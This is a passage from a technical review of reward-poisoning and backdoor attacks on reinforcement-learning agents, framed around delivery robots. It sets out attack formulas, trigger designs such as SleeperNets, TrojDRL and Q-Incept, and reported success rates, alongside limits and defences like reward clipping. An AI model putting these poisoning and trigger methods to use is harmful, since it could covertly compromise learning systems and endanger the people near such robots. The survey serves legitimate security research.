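All these calculations assume that the learner keeps a separate estimate for each action in each state. A robot with a camera sees too many different states for that, so it has to describe each situation by a limited set of numbers, called features, and learn how they relate to reward. False rewards for one action can then change its estimates for other actions, and true rewards for those actions can correct the error.

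Suppose the robot describes each action by one feature, the space it leaves the person. The feature is 1 for yielding and 0.6 for pushing past. The robot assumes the reward is this feature times a weight θ, which it has to learn. The true weight is 1, so the rewards are again 1 and 0.6.

The attacker wants the robot to push past, and leaves the reward for that action at 0.6 to keep the attack cost sublinear. Pushing past has a feature of 0.6, so θ must be 1, which makes the reward for yielding 1. Leaving the reward for pushing past unchanged therefore also fixes the reward for yielding, which remains 0.4 higher.

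Suppose a learner that fits θ by least squares has 1,000 true records of pushing past and 10 false records that give a reward of 0.5 for yielding. It estimates θ as 0.986, so it predicts 0.99 for yielding and 0.59 for pushing past, and goes back to yielding. The prediction for pushing past is always 60% of the prediction for yielding, so pushing past can come out ahead only if the estimate of θ is negative. Making it negative takes at least 0.36 of tampering per episode on average, or 3,600 over 10,000 episodes, compared with 50 before. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, it is impossible.

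Now suppose the robot has two independent features with separate weights, one present only when it yields and the other only when it pushes past. The attacker can lower the weight for yielding from 1 to 0.5 without affecting the other, so the original attack works at its original cost.

*When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?* (2021) showed that some bandits, which are tasks that last one step, are harder to poison than others. If the learner estimates each action's reward separately, an attacker can make it choose a target action nearly every time, with a total change to the rewards that grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts. If rewards depend on features that actions share, some tasks provably cannot be attacked with a total change that grows more slowly than the number of attempts. Solving a convex optimisation problem identifies these tasks.

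### A test for tasks with many steps

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended the test to linear Markov decision processes. In these tasks, d features describe each pair of state and action, and the reward and next-state probabilities are linear in those features. The features can be complicated functions of the state, such as the output of a neural network. A task with a table of Q-values is a special case with one feature for each pair of state and action.

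They call a task attackable for a given target policy if, against any no-regret learner, some attack with a sublinear total cost can make the learner follow the target policy in all but a sublinear number of episodes. To test for this, they look for false reward weights that maximise a gap ε under three constraints:

* In every state that the target policy visits, the Q-value of the target action exceeds that of every other action by at least ε.
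* The rewards for the target actions in those states stay as they are.
* The false weights at each step stay within a size limit (their length as a vector is at most √d).

This is a convex quadratic program, which standard software can solve when the numbers of states and actions are finite. The largest possible gap is ε*. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues prove that the task is attackable if and only if ε* is above 0. They call all other tasks intrinsically robust, because a learner with no special defences can resist the attack.

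In the corridor with one shared feature, the second constraint fixes the weight at 1, so ε* = 0.6 − 1 = −0.4. With two independent features, the program can lower the weight for yielding until it reaches the size limit, so ε* is about 1.88. If false rewards cannot go below 0, ε* is 0.6, which is still positive.

One half of the proof uses the same reasoning as the corridor example. When ε* is positive, the attacker reports the false rewards from the program whenever the learner departs from the target policy. The learner loses at least ε* in apparent reward each time, so it departs at most R/ε* times. The size limit also bounds each change, so the total change to the rewards is sublinear if R is.

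For the other half, the researchers showed that one no-regret learner, a modified version of the LSVI-UCB algorithm, resists sublinear attacks. LSVI-UCB fits its Q-values by least squares and adds a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Suppose a sublinear attack, whose total tampering grows more slowly than T, kept the learner on the target policy. The learner would visit the target policy's states a number of times proportional to T, so the average effect of the tampering on those visits would shrink to zero, and the learner would end up with accurate values for the target actions. If it still preferred those actions, its estimates would satisfy the program's constraints with a gap of at least 0, which contradicts a negative ε*. The case where ε* is exactly 0 needs a separate argument, which covers only false rewards of the form that the program allows.

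A task can therefore be classed as robust even though some learners on it are easy to attack. In the corridor with one shared feature, a learner that ignores the feature and estimates the rewards for yielding and pushing past separately would be successfully poisoned with changes totalling 50. The protection comes from the learner using a true relationship between the two rewards.

Whether the attack can succeed also depends on the range of rewards. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues report that ε* is −0.1 for the two-room example, which matches the 0.5 for staying minus the 0.6 for crossing. This holds if false rewards cannot go below 0, but the size limit in the theorem would allow a negative reward for crossing, and the attack would then succeed.

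Finally, the result applies to only one target policy. An attacker who cannot force an exact behaviour may accept something close to it, so the paper extends the program to a set of acceptable actions in each state. The extension requires all policies that choose from these actions to visit the same states. Otherwise, the learner may drift towards an acceptable action that leads to a state where the attack cannot influence it, and the attacker has to test each policy separately.

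### An attacker who does not know the task

The test requires full knowledge of the rewards and dynamics. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also describe an attacker who knows the features and the target policy but has to learn the rest. The attack has two stages:

1. For the first T₁ episodes, the attacker pays the learner to follow the target policy. The attacker sees each true reward before replacing it, and so collects a clean record of what the target policy earns.
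2. The attacker uses this record to estimate how large a penalty each alternative needs. From then on, the attacker mostly penalises the alternatives, plus a limited correction to the target rewards to make up for the false ones in the first stage.

A long first stage adds to the attack cost, and a short one leaves the attacker with poor estimates. The best compromise is a first stage of about √T episodes, and the total cost then grows with T^(3/4). This growth is sublinear, so the cost per episode falls, but slowly. The attacker needs 16 times as many episodes to halve it, compared with 4 times as many if the total cost grew with √T.

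The guarantee applies only to a particular type of learner, which builds a model of the environment and acts optimistically on it. Every false reward must lie between 0 and 1. The robot must start within a set of states that the attacker has chosen, and no action may take it outside that set. The data from the first stage must cover the features well, and the gap found in each stage must be large enough. The proof also assumes a bound on the learner's regret during the tampering without deriving it. If either stage fails, the attacker learns only that this attack has no guarantee, and another one might still work.

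The bound also contains the factor d^(3/2) · H^(5/2) · S, where H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. For a small task with 10 features, 10 steps and 20 states, this factor is about 200,000. Changing every reward by the maximum of 1 would have a cost of only 10 per episode. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound falls below the cost of this crude attack only after about 10¹⁷ episodes. It describes how the cost grows in the very long run and gives no useful estimate for a real robot.

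### Tests on simulated control tasks

Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues tested their predictions on three simulated tasks. In Half-Cheetah, a two-dimensional legged robot has to run forwards, and the attacker wanted it to run backwards. In MountainCar, a car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and the attacker wanted it to climb the opposite one. In Pendulum, the learner has to swing a pendulum upright, and the attacker wanted it to hold the pendulum out to the right at 90 degrees.

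None of these tasks is linear, so the researchers used CTRL, an existing method that trains neural networks to find features in which a task is approximately linear. Its results vary between runs, and for the same task the program classified some of the learned representations as attackable and others as robust. The researchers repeated the training, with early stopping and hand-tuned settings, until they had 100 representations of each kind for every task. They then attacked each one for up to 20,000 episodes, with full knowledge of the representation.

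| Task | Predicted attackable: attacker reached the goal | Predicted robust: attacker missed the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 91% |
| MountainCar | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The predictions were right in most cases, but the attacker still reached the goal in 7% to 12% of the cases that the program had classified as robust. Some of the success criteria were also loose. In MountainCar, the attack counted as a success if the car's average position was left of its starting point, even if the car never reached the top of the left hill.

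The researchers measured cost by fitting a straight line to the total tampering early in each run and checking whether the later total stayed below it. The total stayed below the line in every case predicted to be attackable, and did not stay below it in 92% to 95% of the cases predicted to be robust. Staying below the line does not prove that the cost is sublinear, because an attack whose cost per episode fell to a lower constant level would also stay below it.

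Experiments on small artificial tasks also tested how errors in the estimated task affect the verdict. Moderate noise in the reward weights rarely changed a clear verdict, but the strongest noise cut accuracy to 60% when ε* was between −0.1 and 0.1. Noise in the transition probabilities never changed the verdict, while noise in the features often did, even at low levels.

### What the test can establish for a robot

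A robot with a neural policy learns its own features, and the calculation is most sensitive to errors in those features. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that their guarantee covers the learned linear representation and may not hold for the original task. In their conclusion, they write more confidently that the program accurately predicts whether attacks succeed in the original environments. The experiments do not support that stronger claim. Half-Cheetah was judged both attackable and robust in them, so neither verdict can be attributed to the task alone.

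For an engineer, a positive ε* on one learned representation is a warning, but a negative one does not guarantee safety, because the features may change as the robot keeps training, and the sign of ε* may change with them. A large network can also learn to predict quite different rewards for yielding and pushing past in the same situation, which puts it closer to the corridor with independent features, where the attack is easy. This is an inference from the theory, and the paper did not test it.

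With continuous actions, there is always another action almost as good as the target, at least when the features vary smoothly, as with the smallest margin in the previous section. Applied strictly, the test would then give an ε* of 0 or less for every target policy, and every robot with such actions would count as robust. A useful test has to treat nearby actions as equally acceptable to the attacker, as the extension to sets of actions does.

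Training time matters too, because the theorem describes what happens as the number of episodes grows without limit. After 10,000 episodes in the corridor, the attack on the shared feature requires at least 72 times as much total poisoning as the attack on independent features. If the robot learns for only 300 episodes and tries yielding at the same √T rate, the totals are about 108 and 9, a ratio of about 12. An attacker who can influence most of those 300 episodes may be able to carry out either attack.

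## How well does reward tampering work on deep reinforcement learning?

Robots with cameras or continuous movements usually learn with neural networks instead of tables, an approach called deep reinforcement learning. The thresholds that Zhang and colleagues proved for tables do not apply to neural networks. Researchers have mostly studied attacks on deep reinforcement learning through experiments, and all the experiments on robot-like tasks described below took place in simulation.

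Research has also moved towards attackers who know less. *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) introduced an attack that starts with no knowledge of the learning algorithm or the environment. Its total attack cost is provably close to that of the best attack with full knowledge. However, such methods were built for small tasks, and the attacker may need as much computing power as the learner.

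### Paying the learner as if it were in another task

In *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022) designed a much more efficient attack on neural policies. This is an early result, as they knew of only one previous reward attack on deep reinforcement learning, which required the attacker to know how the learner updates its policy.

The attacker first designs an altered task with the same states, actions and dynamics as the real one but different rewards. Each time the robot acts, the attacker replaces the real reward with the altered task's reward. If the real reward is 3 and the altered reward is −22, the attacker subtracts 25. The learner is then training in a fixed environment, so a good algorithm will find a policy that does well in the altered task. The attacker needs to know that the algorithm works, but not which algorithm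 it is.

The altered task has to meet two conditions for the attack to work with little tampering. Its best policies must perform badly in the real task, and it must give the real reward for the actions those policies take. The attacker then has to tamper only when the learner takes other actions. In the corridor example, the attacker penalised yielding and left the reward for pushing past unchanged.

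Xu and colleagues built two attacks on this principle. In the action evasion attack, the attacker generates a random policy and subtracts a fixed amount from the reward whenever the learner's action is close to the one that policy would take. The learner learns to avoid one arbitrary action, or a small range of actions, in every state. In a maze, this can stop it from ever finding the exit. With ten junctions of four directions each, and only one direction at each junction leading out, the attacker has a 94% chance of ruling out the right direction at least once.

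This does little harm on an open floor, where the learner can go around. For such tasks, Xu and colleagues designed the action inducing attack, which penalises every action that is far from the random policy's choice, so the learner ends up behaving much like that policy.

### What a small share of false rewards did

Xu and colleagues tested both attacks on eight simulated tasks. Four have a short list of possible actions, such as pushing a cart left or right to balance a pole. On these they attacked two versions of DQN, which trains a network to output a Q-value for each action. In the other four, a jointed figure has to run, hop, walk or swim using continuous movements. There they attacked DDPG, TD3 and SAC, which are actor-critic methods, and PPO, which improves its policy in small steps using only recent experience. Training lasted 80,000 to 120,000 steps in the first group and 600,000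 in the second.

The paper gives the most detailed results for Hopper, a one-legged figure that has to hop forwards for up to 1,000 steps. Without tampering, SAC reached a return (the total reward in one episode) of about 3,500. Under the action evasion attack, SAC's return was 3,335 when the attacker could subtract 25 from the reward on 0.5% of steps, 2,220 at 1%, and 55 at 2%. TD3 was easier to disrupt, and its return fell to 159 at 1%. These returns are averages over ten runs, using the best policy found at any point in each run, so a developer who kept the best policy would still have been affected.

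The type of tampering mattered far more than the amount. When the attacker changed rewards at random moments on 2% of steps, SAC still scored 3,492. Reversing the sign of the true reward on 1% of steps also had no visible effect on SAC. Other researchers had used sign reversal to test their algorithms' robustness, and Xu and colleagues warn that passing such a weak test can give a false sense of security.

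The action inducing attack did less harm on Hopper. When it corrupted 2% of steps, it lowered SAC's return only to 2,901, although it was the stronger attack on some other tasks. On LunarLander, both attacks failed against one version of DQN. Xu and colleagues suggest that their assumption about efficient learning may not hold in that case.

In one test with PPO on Swimmer, the attacker had more knowledge. The average return over the whole of training was about 30 without an attack. It fell to about 15 when the attacker penalised a random policy's actions, and to about −2 when the attacker penalised an expert policy's. An attacker who already knows how to do the task well can therefore cause more damage with the same method. However, the limit on tampering was loose, allowing a root-mean-square change of 1 per step when the untampered learner earned only about 0.03 per step.

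The individual changes were also large in the main experiments. On Hopper, a good policy earns about 3.5 per step, so subtracting 25 gives the learner a reward of roughly −21. Across the eight tasks, the cap on each change was about three to seven times the gap in average reward per step between the best and worst policies. Smaller changes had little effect, and increasing them beyond a certain size added nothing. This resembles the thresholds proved for tabular reinforcement learning, but Xu and colleagues found it by experiment and cannot calculate the critical size in advance.

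Later research has looked for moments when a smaller change is enough. SAC trains two critics, and *When Critics Disagree* (2026) describes an attack that triggers only when their estimates differ strongly. It then subtracts a small amount from the reward with a set probability, so the changes follow no regular pattern. The target was a wireless control system, not a robot. The attacker also has to know how much the critics disagree, and would have to estimate this without access to the learner.

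### Aiming at a target policy

The 2022 attacks could ruin a policy but not choose one, and Xu and colleagues list this as a limitation. Xu and Singh (2025), in *Universal Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, present an attack that aims at a target policy without knowing the algorithm or the environment's dynamics. The detailed figures below are from their earlier preprint, *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Singh, 2023). They judge an attack by three measures:

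* **Distance from the target (ε)** is the average difference between the learner's action and the target action over all training steps. It ranges from 0, when the actions are identical, to 1, when they are as far apart as possible. In tasks with a short list of actions, it is the share of steps on which the learner departs from the target.
* **Total change (C)** is the sum of all changes to the rewards, ignoring their signs.
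* **Largest single change (B)** is the biggest change to any one reward.

At each step, the attacker subtracts an amount proportional to the distance between the learner's action and the target action:

false reward = true reward − Δ × distance

Suppose a robot can drive at any speed from 1 m/s backwards to 1 m/s forwards, and the attacker wants it to stop. If it drives forwards at 0.5 m/s, its distance from the target is 0.5/2 = 0.25 of the speed range, and with Δ at 20 the attacker subtracts 5 from the reward. At 0.1 m/s the attacker subtracts only 1. Because the penalty shrinks as the robot gets closer to the target speed, the learner can work out which way to adjust. Xu and Singh also tried a flat penalty on every action outside a fixed distance from the target. It worked less well, because a narrow zone is hard for the learner to find and a wide one allows behaviour too far from the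 target.

The attacker does not need to know the true reward function, and the budget is easy to calculate. The largest single change is at most Δ, and the average change per step is Δ × ε. Xu and Singh prove that the total change stays below a certain fraction of Δ times the number of steps if the learner is efficient and can learn the altered task. They assume both conditions and support them with experiments. Their bound grows in proportion to the number of steps, so it does not establish the sublinear total proved in the linear theory for some tasks.

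Another experiment tested the effect of the attacker's budget running out during training. On HalfCheetah, the learner stayed close to the target policy for a long time after the tampering stopped, then drifted away slowly. By then it had learned to avoid other actions, so it rarely tried them and received few of their true rewards. A cruder attack, which also added a reward for every target action, used up its budget early. The learner kept taking the target actions, received their true rewards and corrected itself much sooner.

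### Ruining a policy costs less than choosing one

The table compares what each goal required in simulation. The first two rows come from the 2022 experiments and the others from the 2023 preprint. The average change in the first two rows is an upper limit, calculated from the cap and the share of steps. The random target policies are not designed for any task, while the expert policy performs the original task well.

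| Goal, task and learner | Largest single change | Share of steps changed | Average change per step | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin: Hopper, SAC | 25 | 2% | at most 0.5 | return fell from 3,496 to 55 |
| Ruin: Hopper, TD3 | 25 | 1% | at most 0.25 | return fell from 3,502 to 159 |
| Force a random policy: Acrobot, DQN | 5 | 2% | 0.10 | distance fell from 0.68 to 0.02 |
| Force a random policy: Hopper, DDPG | 20 | nearly all | 1.6 | distance fell from 0.42 to 0.08 |
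| Force an expert policy: Hopper, DDPG | 20 | nearly all | 4.2 | distance fell from 0.52 to 0.21 |

On Hopper, forcing the learner to adopt a target policy took at least three times as much tampering per step as ruining its policy. For the expert target, the average change of 4.2 per step was larger than the roughly 3.5 that a good policy earns, so the attacker contributed more to the learner's reward signal than the task did. Ruining a policy is easier because the attacker can accept any of many bad policies, whereas forcing a target policy requires correcting the learner in every state it visits. With continuous movements, the learner almost never matches the target action exactly, so the attacker keeps changing the reward a little on nearly every step.

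Acrobot, a two-part pendulum that has to swing itself up, is the exception. It has only a few possible actions, so the learner can match the target exactly, and the attacker then doesn't need to change any rewards. The learner departed from the random target on only 2% of steps.

The comparison is rough, since the learners differ and the two papers measure success differently. The distance measure also compares only actions, not their consequences. A hopping figure whose actions differ from the target policy's by an average of 8% of the possible range might still fall when the target policy would not. Results were weaker on Walker2d, a two-legged walking figure. Trying to force an expert policy on a SAC learner there took an average reward change of 9 per step and only lowered the distance from 0.54 to 0.30.

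Random policies were easier to force on the learner than expert ones, and Xu and Singh do not explain why. One possible reason is that an untrained network gives similar actions in most states, which is a simple pattern to learn, while an expert hopper has to time each movement. If so, an attacker may need less tampering to make a robot do something simple, such as stop, than something skilled, but nobody has tested this on a robot.

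### Tampering with stored data

In online learning, false rewards also affect which data the learner collects, so an attacker can keep it from ever seeing good behaviour. *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gumaste and Singh, 2024) points out that a learner trained from a fixed log sees the recorded good actions whatever rewards the attacker attaches to them. Modern offline methods are also pessimistic, meaning they avoid behaviour that the log does not cover. If the log contains mostly competent driving, a pessimistic robot will tend to drive competently even with poor rewards.

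The attacker's options are therefore limited to policies that the log supports. In Xu, Gumaste and Singh's attack, the attacker looks for the best and the worst of these, then changes the rewards so that the worst seem best and the best seem worst. The attacker does not see the training or know the algorithm. Both the change to each record and the total change are limited.

When the change to each record is capped, attackers treat many records alike, although some influence training far more than others. In the technical report *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Qiu, Zhao and Li (December 2025) instead limit the total tampering across the log and let the attacker decide how to spread it. They measure a record's influence by its temporal difference (TD) error, the gap between the learner's current Q-value and the value that the record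 implies. The Q-learning rule narrows this gap a little at each update.

A large temporal-difference (TD) error means that the record disagrees with the learner's current value estimate, so training on it updates the network more. Qiu and colleagues maximise the sum of the change to each record multiplied by the size of its TD error, while limiting the sum of the squared changes. The solution makes each change proportional to the size of the record's TD error.

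For example, suppose one of 100 records has a TD error of 10, the rest have errors of 0.1, and the squared changes can add up to at most 1. If the attacker changes every record equally, each change is 0.1 and the sum of the changes weighted by TD error is about 2. If the changes are proportional to the errors, the record with the large error gets a change of almost 1, the others get about 0.01 each, and the weighted sum is about 10. If all the errors were equal, the two methods would be identical.

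The researchers report results for Walker2d with four offline learners and seven attack settings each. For a learner called CQL, the untampered return was 3,718. In the setting that did the most damage, the return fell to the following levels:

* 3,152 with random noise on randomly chosen records
* 2,129 with changes in the most harmful direction, on randomly chosen records
* 929 with the same kind of change on the records with the largest TD errors, all under the same cap
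* 681 with changes in proportion to the TD errors

Most of the damage therefore came from choosing the direction and the records well, and spreading the budget in proportion to the errors added less. The advantage over equal caps was larger in some other settings, including one where the proportional method lowered the return to 1,491, compared with 2,336 for equal caps. The proportional method did more damage in 27 of the 28 comparisons. The exception was against CQL, where equal caps lowered the return to 859 and the proportional method to 924, although the report states that the proportional method won in every setting.

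IQL, another of the four learners, held up better, with its return falling from 1,779 to 1,197 at worst. In three of its seven settings, changing the records with the largest TD errors did less harm than changing random records under the same cap, which casts some doubt on TD error as a general guide to a record's influence.

These figures are left out of the table above because the attacker can change the stored states as well as the rewards, and the budget is not measured in units of reward. Qiu and colleagues aim only to lower performance, not to force a chosen policy. They claim their attack evades detection but report no test of this. Concentrating the budget on a few records leaves most of the log almost clean, which would help against a check on overall statistics, but it makes those records easier to spot when each one is checked.

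### What the simulations leave out

All the simulated tasks described here give a reward at every step. A delivery robot that gets one success label per delivery receives only 300 rewards in 300 deliveries of 200 steps each, or 60,000 steps. An attacker who wants to discourage one movement can only mark the whole delivery as failed, which also penalises the other 199 steps. The learner would need many deliveries to associate the false labels with that movement. Because the label can only be 0 or 1, the attacker also cannot change a reward by several times its normal size.

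Sparse rewards do not necessarily make a robot safer, since each label has more influence on what the robot learns. Two per cent of 300 delivery labels is only six, and a recipient could falsify that many by hand. None of these papers tests a reward of this kind, so they do not show whether six false labels would have a lasting effect.

Simulated learners also often train for millions of steps. The runs here were shorter, but a physical robot making ten decisions a second would still need almost 17 hours of continuous movement to complete 600,000 steps. Attacking 2% of those steps means 12,000 false rewards, and it is unclear whether a shorter run would need the same share or the same number. The simulated learners also started from nothing and tried a wide range of actions. A robot that starts from a trained policy seldom tries actions far from its usual ones, so a penalty on unusual actions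 would rarely apply, and forcing an unfamiliar behaviour would probably take longer.

In the online attacks, the attacker is present throughout training, sees every state and action, and can change the reward before the learner receives it. These attacks can run with little computation. In one test, the action evasion attack needed about two minutes for 600 episodes, while an older attack took almost two hours. Getting the required access is harder, because a person who shares a corridor with the robot sees only some of its deliveries and can influence only a few of its labels.

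## How do tampered rewards plant a hidden trigger in a policy?

The attacks described so far affect a robot's behaviour all the time, so a developer who watches the finished robot has a fair chance of noticing them. A backdoored robot misbehaves only when the trigger comes into view, such as a coloured patch on a corridor wall, so it passes ordinary tests.

### Two aims in one policy

*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) measures a backdoor attack by its success and its stealth. Success is the probability that the policy takes the target action when the trigger is present, averaged over all states. Stealth depends on the gap in value between the poisoned policy and a normally trained one in the real task without the trigger, and a smaller gap means a stealthier attack. *TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega and colleagues, 2019) also states that a normally trained policy should perform about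 as well with the trigger as without it, because if the trigger already confused an untampered robot, the misbehaviour would not come from the poisoning.

A policy can meet both aims because it responds to what the robot observes, and the trigger changes the observation. In the corridor example, yielding pays 1.0, pushing past pays 0.6, and γ is 0.9. Suppose the attacker adds the patch to the robot's observation on 0.5% of steps, and on those steps reports a reward of 1.0 for pushing past and 0 for yielding. A learner that keeps a table of Q-values has separate rows for the two situations, and ends up with these values:

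| Observation | Yield | Push past |
|---|---|---|
| Person ahead | 10 | 9.6 |
| Person ahead, patch on the wall | 9 | 10 |

The first row is what training on untampered rewards would produce. A developer who tests a thousand encounters without the patch will see the robot yield every time. The reward curve from training also looks normal, because the best action earns 1.0 per step in both rows. The developer would have to show the robot the right cue to find the problem by testing, and only the attacker knows that cue.

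A neural network does not store a separate row for each observation, as a table would, so what it learns about triggered observations can also change how it responds to ordinary ones. Attackers reduce this effect by poisoning few steps and by choosing a trigger that rarely or never occurs naturally.

### Paying for the wanted action

Kiourti and colleagues describe TrojDRL as the first training-time trojan attack on deep reinforcement learning. They attacked actor-critic learners playing six Atari games. The trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel patch in the top left corner of the screen. On a small share of training steps, the attacker added the patch and replaced the reward with +1 if the learner took the target action and −1 otherwise.

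The penalty for other actions matters as much as the reward for the target action. An actor-critic learner strengthens an action when it turns out better than the critic predicted for that state, and the difference is called the advantage. Giving the target action +1 and all others −1 when the patch is present creates a large advantage for the target action. If every action received +1 there, the critic would learn to predict +1, and no action would have an advantage over the others.

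Kiourti and colleagues consider two attackers. The strong attacker runs the training for the developer, for example as a cloud service, and can change states, actions and rewards. This attacker forces the learner to take the target action on half of the poisoned steps and some other action on the other half, so that the training data contain many examples of both. The weak attacker supplies a tampered training environment and can change only the states and rewards that the learner receives.

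In the attacks with a target action, poisoning 20,000 of 80 million training steps (0.025%) was enough to make the policies take that action 99% to 100% of the time when the patch was present. In the game Breakout, the player has to keep a ball in the air with a paddle. With the patch on every frame, the poisoned policies lost a life after 24 to 26 frames on average, little more than the time between two hits of the ball, while a normal policy lasted 723 frames. Without the patch, the poisoned policies lasted 621 to 660 frames and the normal policy lasted 613, a difference well within the variation between games.

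An attacker can also plant a trigger without choosing a specific harmful action. On each poisoned step, the attacker substitutes a random action and sets the reward to +1, so the policy learns to act almost at random when the patch appears. This attack needed more poisoned steps than one that targets a specific action, but it caused failures just as quickly.

These results come from video games with a short list of possible actions. Kiourti and colleagues expected backdoors to work on controllers with continuous outputs too, but did not demonstrate this. At ten decisions a second, a physical robot would need about 93 days to complete 80 million steps.

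### Cancelling the later consequences

A fixed reward for the target action can be too small if that action has lasting consequences. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, show this with a very small task, restated here for a robot. The robot can keep working, which gives a reward of 1 on every later step, or switch itself off, which gives no reward and ends the episode. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, continuing to work has a value of 9.

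Suppose the attacker wants the robot to switch off when it sees the trigger patch. The robot normally earns a reward of 1 per step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. If the attacker changes the reward to +c for switching off and −c for carrying on when the patch is present, switching off is worth c and carrying on is worth 9 − c, so c has to exceed 4.5. With γ at 0.99, carrying on is worth 99 − c, so c has to exceed 49.5. A value of c that works in one task can therefore be too small in another.

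In *SleeperNets*, Rathbun and colleagues prove that for some tasks no fixed reward bonus c works. In their example, the alternative to the target action leads to later states that also carry the trigger, and the robot collects +c in each of them. Raising c therefore makes both actions more attractive.

A fixed bonus reward in triggered states can also damage the robot's ordinary behaviour, because a longer route gives the robot more chances to collect the bonus. In a second example, the longer route becomes the better one when the discount factor γ exceeds 1 − β, where β is the share of steps that carry the trigger. If 0.5% of steps carry the trigger, γ must be above 0.995, so at low poisoning rates the problem mainly affects learners with a very long horizon.

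SleeperNets replaces the fixed payment with one that depends on what happens next. On a triggered step, the attacker sets the reward as follows:

false reward = (1 for the target action, 0 for any other) − γ × (value of the next state)

The subtracted term cancels everything the robot would earn afterwards. When the robot in the example sees the patch and carries on, it receives 0 − 9 = −9, which offsets the 9 it goes on to earn, so carrying on is worth 0. Switching off has no later rewards to cancel and is worth 1. These values are the same in any task, with the target action worth 1 and every other action worth 0.

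The attacker also adjusts the reward on the step just before the trigger appears, so that a state looks equally valuable with or without the patch. The robot then has no reason to seek out or avoid the patch.

Rathbun and colleagues prove that, in the tampered task, a policy is optimal in the triggered states if and only if it always takes the target action there, and optimal in the ordinary states if and only if it is optimal in the real task. An ideal learner would therefore achieve both of the attacker's aims. The proof assumes that triggered states never occur naturally and that the attacker knows the value of every state under the current policy. It does not establish how much training a real learner would need.

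In practice the attacker estimates these values by waiting until an episode ends and adding up the rewards the robot collected after each step. This requires the outer-loop access described at the start of the report. The attacker changes some of the stored states and rewards before the learner uses them, but does not need to change any actions.

The attack was tested in six simulated environments, including two Atari games, a merging car and a wheeled robot called Safety Car. Every test used PPO as the learner, and every environment had a finite set of actions. Safety Car measures distances to nearby objects, and its trigger was a set of readings that placed a vase on each of its four sides, which is impossible because the environment has only one vase. The table gives the average attack success over three training runs. BadRL is an earlier attack that poisons the states where the target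 action would do the most harm.

| Environment | SleeperNets | TrojDRL, rewards and states only | BadRL, handmade trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout (Atari) | 100% | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| Safety Car | 100% | 86.7% | 70.6% |
| Merging car | 100% | 57.2% | 0.2% |

The attacker poisoned at most 0.5% of steps, and the policies poisoned by SleeperNets still earned at least 96.5% as much reward as unpoisoned ones in all six environments. Breakout, where the older attacks had looked strong, was an easy case.

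The 100% figures come from the best settings that Rathbun and colleagues tried for each attack. With smaller reward changes in the merging task, the average success of SleeperNets was only 28% to 34%. They calculated success by adding the trigger to every observation of an ordinary episode and checking how likely the policy was to choose the target action. This doesn't measure what would then happen to the car.

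### When false rewards have to stay in range

A simple range check can catch SleeperNets, just as it can catch the large penalties discussed earlier. In the Atari game Q\*bert, true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but Rathbun and colleagues found that SleeperNets and TrojDRL produced rewards as high as 6 and as low as −5. Many training programs also routinely clip rewards to a fixed range, which can unintentionally undo the attack.

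Suppose that, in the example of the robot that can switch itself off, the program clips all rewards to between 0 and 1. The most an attacker can do is give a reward of 1 for switching off and 0 for carrying on. Switching off is then worth 1, and carrying on is still worth 9. Forcing the robot to switch off more often during training, as the strong version of TrojDRL does, would not help the attacker, because the learner would only collect more evidence that switching off is worth 1.

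*Adversarial Inception* solves this by rewriting the stored action. After an episode ends, the attacker looks for a step on which the robot did something that led to high rewards, adds the patch to the stored observation, and replaces the stored action with the target action. In the example, the record now pairs the patch and "switch off" with all the rewards that the robot earned by carrying on. If the attacker also sets the reward on that step to 1, switching off in front of the patch appears to be worth 1 + 9 = 10, while carrying on is worth at most 9 if its own reward on that step is 0. The robot never switched off during these episodes, and will first do so when someone shows it the patch after deployment.

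The attacker needs to falsify actions at steps with high returns, because the policy learns to favour a falsified action only if high rewards followed it. In an attack called Q-Incept, the attacker finds these steps by training a separate network to estimate Q-values from the logged data. Rathbun and colleagues, who developed Q-Incept, prove that the underlying method achieves both of the attacker's aims in any task, even though every false reward stays within the natural range. They tested the attack in simulation on Atari games, a simplified driving task, a navigation task and the defence of a computer network, and report 100% success in several environments with little effect on ordinary performance.

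This matches the result of Rangi and colleagues on attacks without a trigger, where control over actions made up for a fixed reward range. The extra power requires write access to the states, actions and rewards in the training log. Changing the actions also leaves records that don't match what the robot did. On a physical robot, a separate log of the motor commands would expose the mismatch, unless the attacker had changed that log too.

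### Adjusting the payment during training

Attackers who use a fixed reward to plant a trigger have to find a value that works by trial and error. *UNIDOOR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested TrojDRL with different reward values on 38 backdoor designs across six simulated tasks. Success varied widely, the attack sometimes failed completely, and no single value worked for every design.

UNIDOOR adjusts the tampered reward while the victim trains. Ma and colleagues observed that a larger tampered reward strengthens the backdoor but harms the robot's ordinary performance. The attacker therefore tracks both, using the episodes in the victim's replay buffer (the past experience it trains on). Ordinary performance is measured as a running average of the total reward per episode, rescaled by estimates of the best and worst possible totals. Based on these measurements, the attacker raises or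 lowers the tampered reward, but not often, because frequent changes can destabilise training.

The attacker starts poisoning only after the victim has completed a set number of episodes or reached a certain level of performance. Learning one action in response to one cue is much easier than learning the real task, so a backdoor planted too early can dominate training.

Ma and colleagues assume an attacker who can alter the victim's observations and edit its replay buffer but does not know the learning algorithm or its settings. They tested their attack, UNIDOOR, in simulation on 11 tasks with 53 backdoor designs and three learning algorithms, and report that it outperformed earlier attacks.

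One of their findings that is particularly relevant to robots is that, in tasks with continuous actions, changing states and rewards was often not enough, and the attacker had to write the target action into the stored records. Suppose a robot usually drives at about 0.5 m/s with small random variations, and the attacker wants it to reverse at full speed when it sees the patch. The robot almost never reverses at full speed during training, so the attacker has almost no such actions to reward. If the robot instead chose from a short list of actions, exploration would soon produce every one of them.

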